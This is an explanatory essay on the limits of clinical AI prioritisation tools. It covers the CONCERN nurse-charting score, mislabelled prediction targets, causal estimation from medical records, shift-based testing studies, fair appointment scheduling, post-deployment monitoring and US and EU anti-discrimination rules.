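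How the study chose its patients adds another uncertainty. If staff began recording observations more often, more patients might have crossed the high-risk threshold briefly, including some who were less ill. Mortality in the high-risk group would then have fallen even if care had stayed the same.

The hospitals also changed more than their software. The rapid response team saw 37.5% of high-risk patients after the rollout, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. If the extra visits saved lives, a simpler trigger for them might have saved lives too. The study is good evidence that the whole programme is worth testing in a randomised trial, but it provides little evidence of how much the index itself contributed.

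### When charting stops reflecting worry

CONCERN works only if extra charting reflects extra worry, and the amount of charting that signals worry varies between units. Suppose one unit requires vital signs every four hours and another every six. Over 12 hours, a routine patient on the first unit has three checks, and so does a patient on the second whose nurse added one out of worry. Separating checks at common times from those at uncommon times helps to distinguish the two patients, and the model also takes the patient's location into account. But Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who was not part of the trial team, points out in the UCSF CODEX interview that charting varies even between nurses on the same unit.

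Staff may also chart differently once they know that charting affects a score. A nurse who can't get a doctor's attention might add comments to turn the icon yellow. Gleason thinks this could be good, and it is if the nurse is right. More dangerously, a nurse who trusts a green icon may skip a check, which makes the icon more likely to stay green. The trial's result includes any such effects that appeared while it ran, and they didn't cancel the benefit. The trial can't show what would happen after years of use, or if managers began to judge nurses by their patients' scores. Retraining the model on the altered charting could make matters worse, as with other deployed models.

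Short staffing is probably the most serious threat. A worried nurse might want to check a patient six times in 12 hours but have time for only three checks, which looks routine. Gleason also notes that on hectic shifts, which are more likely when patients are very ill, staff may take vital signs promptly but enter them much later. Rossetti and colleagues say that software can detect late entries. That helps with cleaning training data, but the live score still can't use information that hasn't been entered yet.

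Workload may affect nurses' worry as well as their charting. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* acknowledges that workload could change how nurses perceive risk, and that the study didn't account for this. A useful test of CONCERN would compare how many deteriorating patients it misses on well-staffed and short-staffed shifts.

### Care that never enters the chart

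Much of what nurses do leaves little or no record. A nurse may sit with a frightened patient, explain a diagnosis again after the doctor has gone, or notice that someone has stopped eating. *Nurses as guardians of time* argues that nurses continuously interpret what they observe, which periodic measurements capture poorly. CONCERN can work despite this gap, because it needs only enough charting to distinguish the patients nurses are worried about from the rest. The gap matters more if a hospital uses recorded tasks to decide how many nurses a unit needs.

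Nurses and their advocates have objected to scheduling software more generally. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, begins with a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. Software decides how many nurses work each shift at her hospital, and she can't find anyone able to override it. One of her patients throws a shoe at the screen that is supposed to explain his discharge, because he wants to talk to a person. The story shows what nurses fear, but not how often such things happen. Wells and Park acknowledge that there is limited evidence about how hospitals use these tools and who bears the costs.

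Task-based tools can undercount care even when they allow for unrecorded work. Suppose two units each record 40 hours of tasks per shift. One also needs 10 hours of unrecorded care, while the other needs 25 because it has many confused patients. A tool that adds a standard 25% for unrecorded work allocates 50 hours of nursing to each unit, but the second unit needs 65.

If nurses on the understaffed unit complete every recorded task, the time they spend on comfort and explanation falls from 25 hours to 10, and the unit appears in the log to be coping. If they cut all their work by the same proportion, recorded tasks fall to about 31 hours, and a tool that relies on the latest records will allow only 38 hours next time. A hospital could find the shortfall by having someone observe a sample of shifts. Managers could fairly reply that a fixed number of patients per nurse also ignores these differences,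 so the software may be no worse than what it replaces.

Columbia Technology Ventures says CONCERN could be used to estimate a unit's staffing needs. The trial tested the scores as a way to alert staff to individual patients, not to estimate staffing needs. If nurses on a short-staffed unit chart less, their patients will look safer than they are, and a manager who relies on the scores might send the unit fewer nurses.

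## Repairs and the information each one needs

Researchers needed a randomised trial to show that CONCERN saved lives, because nurses' charting alone could not have shown it. The other repairs also need information from outside the log. Researchers can sometimes get it by talking to the clinicians who make a decision, but sometimes they have to follow patients for years.

### Checking the target before training

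The care-management developers could have compared spending with illness before they trained a model. In *Burying the Lead* (AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2025), Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues studied why designers use unsuitable targets. They searched for papers on clinical decision tools that use the free text in medical records, and found ten from 2023 and early 2024 that described how the developers built a model. For each paper, they worked out what the tool would have to predict to meet its clinical goal and compared this with what the model predicted. The two didn't match in three of the ten papers.

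| Clinical goal | What the model learned to predict | What the data lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's priority criteria | The categories staff had given to past referrals | Enough referrals that staff had sorted by the criteria |
| Find depression early in patients having cancer treatment | Recorded diagnoses of depression | Depression that nobody had diagnosed |
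| Choose the best treatment for lower back pain | The treatment to which each patient was referred | How the patients fared afterwards |

The developers discussed these problems in their papers. They went ahead because better data would have taken too much time or money, and because the data they had could still serve other goals. Automating referrals would save time, for example, even if the model copied old decisions. The back-pain researchers could test whether adding text improved predictions, whatever the target was. These are reasonable research aims, but the abstracts made the limits hard to see. The back-pain abstract described the model as suggesting "optimal treatments", although the data didn't show which treatments had worked.

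Kernahan and colleagues say that ten papers are too few to estimate how common the problem is. They don't claim that the other seven targets were valid, since a bad label may not be apparent from the paper. They recommend that developers invest in suitable datasets and decide in advance what would make them stop. For the depression tool, researchers could give a standard questionnaire to 300 patients. If 60 were depressed and the records had identified only 24 of them, the developers would know that their target missed 60% of cases.

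### Estimating the effect of treatment from records

A hospital that wants to rank patients by how much a treatment would help them must estimate the treatment's effect. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* what researchers must assume to estimate it from records. Patients with the same recorded features must have had some chance of receiving each treatment, a condition called overlap. No unrecorded factor can have influenced both the treatment and the outcome, a problem called hidden confounding. The treatment must be the same for everyone who gets it, and treating one patient must not affect another's outcome. Infections that spread on a ward violate this last condition, because treating one patient can change whether others are infected.

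Researchers can partly check overlap by training a model to predict which patients got the treatment. If it predicts this very well, similar patients nearly always got the same treatment, so there is little to compare. If it predicts poorly, treatment may have varied enough, or the model may be bad. Tjandra and colleagues therefore advise asking the clinicians who choose the treatment, because they may know of patients they would never give it to.

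As with the sepsis policies, no check on the log can rule out hidden confounding, but researchers can work out how much uncertainty it leaves. Suppose doctors give a drug to 50 of 100 patients with the same recorded features. Of the 50 who get it, 10 die, and of the 50 who don't, 15 die. If all 100 had received the drug, the death rate would have been

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × u,

where u is the death rate that the 50 untreated patients would have had with the drug. If the two groups were equally ill, u is 20% and the drug saves lives. But if doctors gave the drug to patients who looked stronger, u could be 30% and the drug could be useless. The log would be the same either way.

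Without further assumptions, u could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and so could the death rate the treated patients would have had without the drug. The drug could therefore prevent up to 55 deaths per 100 patients or cause up to 45.

Researchers can narrow this range by assuming a limit on the strength of hidden confounding. Gutman and colleagues propose a system that calculates the range of possible benefit under such a limit and makes no recommendation if the range includes both benefit and harm. This is a sensible safeguard, but someone with clinical knowledge has to choose the limit. If it is too low, the system will make recommendations that the data don't support.

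Tjandra and colleagues also suggest testing the method on a treatment that experts know has no effect, or on an invented one. If the method finds an effect, something is wrong. Passing the test is only mild reassurance, because doctors may have chosen the real treatment for different reasons. Trying several methods has a similar weakness, since they may agree only because they all lack the same variable. Tjandra and colleagues conclude that results from records are hypotheses to test in trials, which seems right.

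### Learning from differences between shifts

A patient's care sometimes depends partly on something unrelated to their illness, such as who is on duty. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this variation in care to study emergency patients whom doctors had not tested for a heart attack. Their data covered 246,265 visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation in about 3% of these visits.

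The researchers first trained a model on tested patients to predict who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. In the held-out data, doctors had found 266 such cases. Taken literally, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would have found another 2,738, which the researchers considered implausible. When they added ECG traces to the model, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had an ECG. The first model did not include these traces, which doctors had seen and used in deciding whom to test.

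The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% died or had another major cardiac event within 30 days, above the 2% at which guidelines call for considering a test. The model had overestimated their risk, but these patients were still in danger. This doesn't show that testing would have helped them, because doctors might have judged some of them too frail for treatment.

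To find out, the researchers compared triage shifts. The nurses at the triage desk see patients first, and what they notice can affect whether a doctor orders a test. For each patient, the researchers calculated how often doctors tested the other patients on the same shift. They then compared shifts while adjusting for the hour, weekday, week and year, and for patients' predicted risk. On a Monday evening, for example, a patient in the highest-risk group had a 19.9% chance of a test on the shifts that tested most and a 16.8% chance on those that tested least. If the shifts differ only in testing, then

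effect of one extra test = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in testing.

Across all patients, being on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to deaths or heart problems over the following year. Among high-risk patients, it reduced both. The 2021 working paper simulates moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the quarter of shifts that tested most. One-year mortality falls by 2.5 percentage points from a base of 7.7%, a reduction of 32%, while the number of tests rises by 15.6%. (The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 34.7%.)

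The evidence that testing helped these patients is more convincing than the estimate of how much it helped. In the simulation, the chance of a test ranges from 5.8% in the lowest quarter of shifts to 32.3% in the highest. Even if every patient moved from the lowest quarter to the highest, by this estimate there would be about one death avoided for every 11 extra tests. That seems like too many deaths avoided for a treatment that the paper assumes reduces deaths by a quarter.

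One possible explanation is that staff on high-testing shifts were more careful in other ways too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that this should have helped patients generally, not only those at high risk of a heart attack. But careful staff might help the sickest patients most, so the reply doesn't rule out this explanation.

The method needs the shift times and a reliable record of deaths, which the researchers took from Social Security data. It also needs a very large number of visits, because shifts had only a small effect on each patient's chance of being tested. It can't show whether testing would help patients whom doctors don't test on any shift.

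### Changing what the software optimises

Accurate predictions can still produce a harmful priority if the software uses them badly. Many clinics book two patients into the same slot because some patients don't turn up. Scheduling software uses a model to predict which patients are likely to miss an appointment, and puts them in or just after the double-booked slots. This reduces a combined measure of patients' waiting time and the clinician's overtime and idle time.

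Suppose two patients booked into the same slot each have a 60% chance of coming. Both will come only 36% of the time, compared with 81% for two patients who each have a 90% chance, so double-booking the first pair is efficient. But each patient who comes has a 60% chance of finding the other there too, and then one of them has to wait despite having kept the appointment.

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. With standard scheduling methods, Black patients in the clinic's data waited about 30% longer than other patients. A more accurate no-show model wouldn't fix this, because the difference in attendance was real.

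The researchers instead changed the objective, replacing all patients' waiting time with that of whichever racial group would wait longest. This eliminated the gap at a similar total cost. They also tried methods that did not use race, but none produced a schedule that was both fair and efficient.

This repair requires a record of each patient's race and a decision that waiting times should be equal, neither of which comes from the no-show predictions. The researchers compared schedules on simulated and real data, so the study doesn't show whether shorter waits improved anyone's health. The new schedule also doesn't address the reasons patients miss appointments. A clinic could use the same predictions to decide who gets a reminder call or help with transport, which might improve attendance without making anyone wait.

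### Copying the clinicians with the best results

Another approach is to train on clinicians whose patients do well. In *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning*, Knecht, Zink and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict clinicians' next actions from a patient's record, much as a language model predicts text. They then estimate which clinician would get the best results for a given kind of patient, and train the model further on that clinician's decisions. The final model suggests what that clinician would probably do.

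This moves the confounding problem from treatments to clinicians. Researchers have to assume that patients with the same record reached clinicians at random, instead of assuming that a drug went to patients at random. Knecht and colleagues argue that this is often plausible in an emergency department, where a patient may see whoever is free. It is much less plausible if a nurse sends the patients who look worst to the most experienced doctor. That doctor's patients may then die more often, so the model will copy someone less skilled.

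Someone who knows how the department assigns patients has to say which description fits. If the department uses a strict rota, its records can support the assumption.

Chance can also make a doctor look better than the others. Suppose 50 doctors are equally good and each treats 100 patients, 10% of whom die on average. The doctor with the best record will typically have only about 4 deaths. Choosing a best doctor for each kind of patient makes this worse, because each doctor will have seen fewer patients of that kind. Knecht and colleagues recommend using separate data to choose clinicians and to evaluate the choice. This would give a less biased estimate of how good the chosen doctor is, but there would still be too few patients to identify the best one reliably.

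The method also assumes that clinicians affect patients only through the actions in the record. If a doctor gets good results by listening carefully or operating skilfully, a model that copies the doctor's orders won't match them. The method doesn't show which of the doctor's actions helped, so the model may copy useless habits along with useful ones. The paper's preliminary tests show that a model can learn to predict clinicians' next actions from emergency department records, but they don't show that following the model would help patients.

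### Randomised deployment and monitoring

A hospital can test a finished model by randomly choosing which wards or patients it is used for, and can monitor it afterwards to detect different problems.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised deployment | Whether the model and staff's response to it change outcomes | Rare harms, and changes after the trial ends |
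| Tracking accuracy on new records | Changes in patients, coding or software | A bad target, and harm that makes predictions look more accurate |
| Incident reports | Errors that someone notices | Patients whom the model ranks too low without anyone noticing |
| Examining a random sample of low-scoring patients | Need that the log didn't record | Whether acting on the scores helps |

Randomisation is the only method in the table that directly measures the model's effect on patients, but it requires many patients. A trial would need about 73,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.8%. It would need more if it randomised whole wards. The CONCERN trial needed fewer because its effect was much larger. Most hospitals could not run a trial of this size alone, or repeat it each time a supplier updates the software.

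Examining low-scoring patients is more practical. If clinicians examine 300 of them at random and find nobody who needed help, the share of low-scoring patients who need it is probably below 1%. If the model gives low scores to 10,000 people, that could still leave nearly 100 who need help.

There is little systematic data on AI errors in ordinary use. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, noted in August that American health care has no central system for tracking how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. It expanded its confidential reporting network to cover AI errors and near misses. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error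 had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

The survey is small, and its figures are shares of respondents, not error rates. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes, which write notes from conversations between doctors and patients, so many of the errors may not involve priorities. The 35% who weren't sure may be the most informative result, because ranking errors are hard to notice. A doctor can spot a wrong drug in a note, but when software ranks a patient 400th instead of 40th, the only sign is that the patient doesn't get a phone call. Nobody would have reported the care-management algorithm's bias as an incident, because it became visible only when researchers compared thousands of patients.

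### Rules against discrimination

American law gives hospitals some reason to look for such bias. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* adds that organisations must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when using these tools.

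In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule. The US health department says the case concerned gender identity (HHS, 2026), and its Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. The ban on racial discrimination through decision tools therefore appears to still apply.

A newer federal rule may weaken Section 1557 in practice. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), published on October 9, describes a final rule under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to establish discrimination under Title VI. Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination is based on Title VI, so it may become harder to challenge a model like the care-management algorithm, which gave Black patients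 lower priority without using race. It isn't yet clear how HHS will apply the two rules together. The race-aware appointment schedule could raise the opposite legal question, because it uses race deliberately.

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to examine their training data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. This requirement comes closer than the American rule to checking target validity. But a developer who checked only that the spending records were accurate and covered every group could still have trained the care-management model on them.
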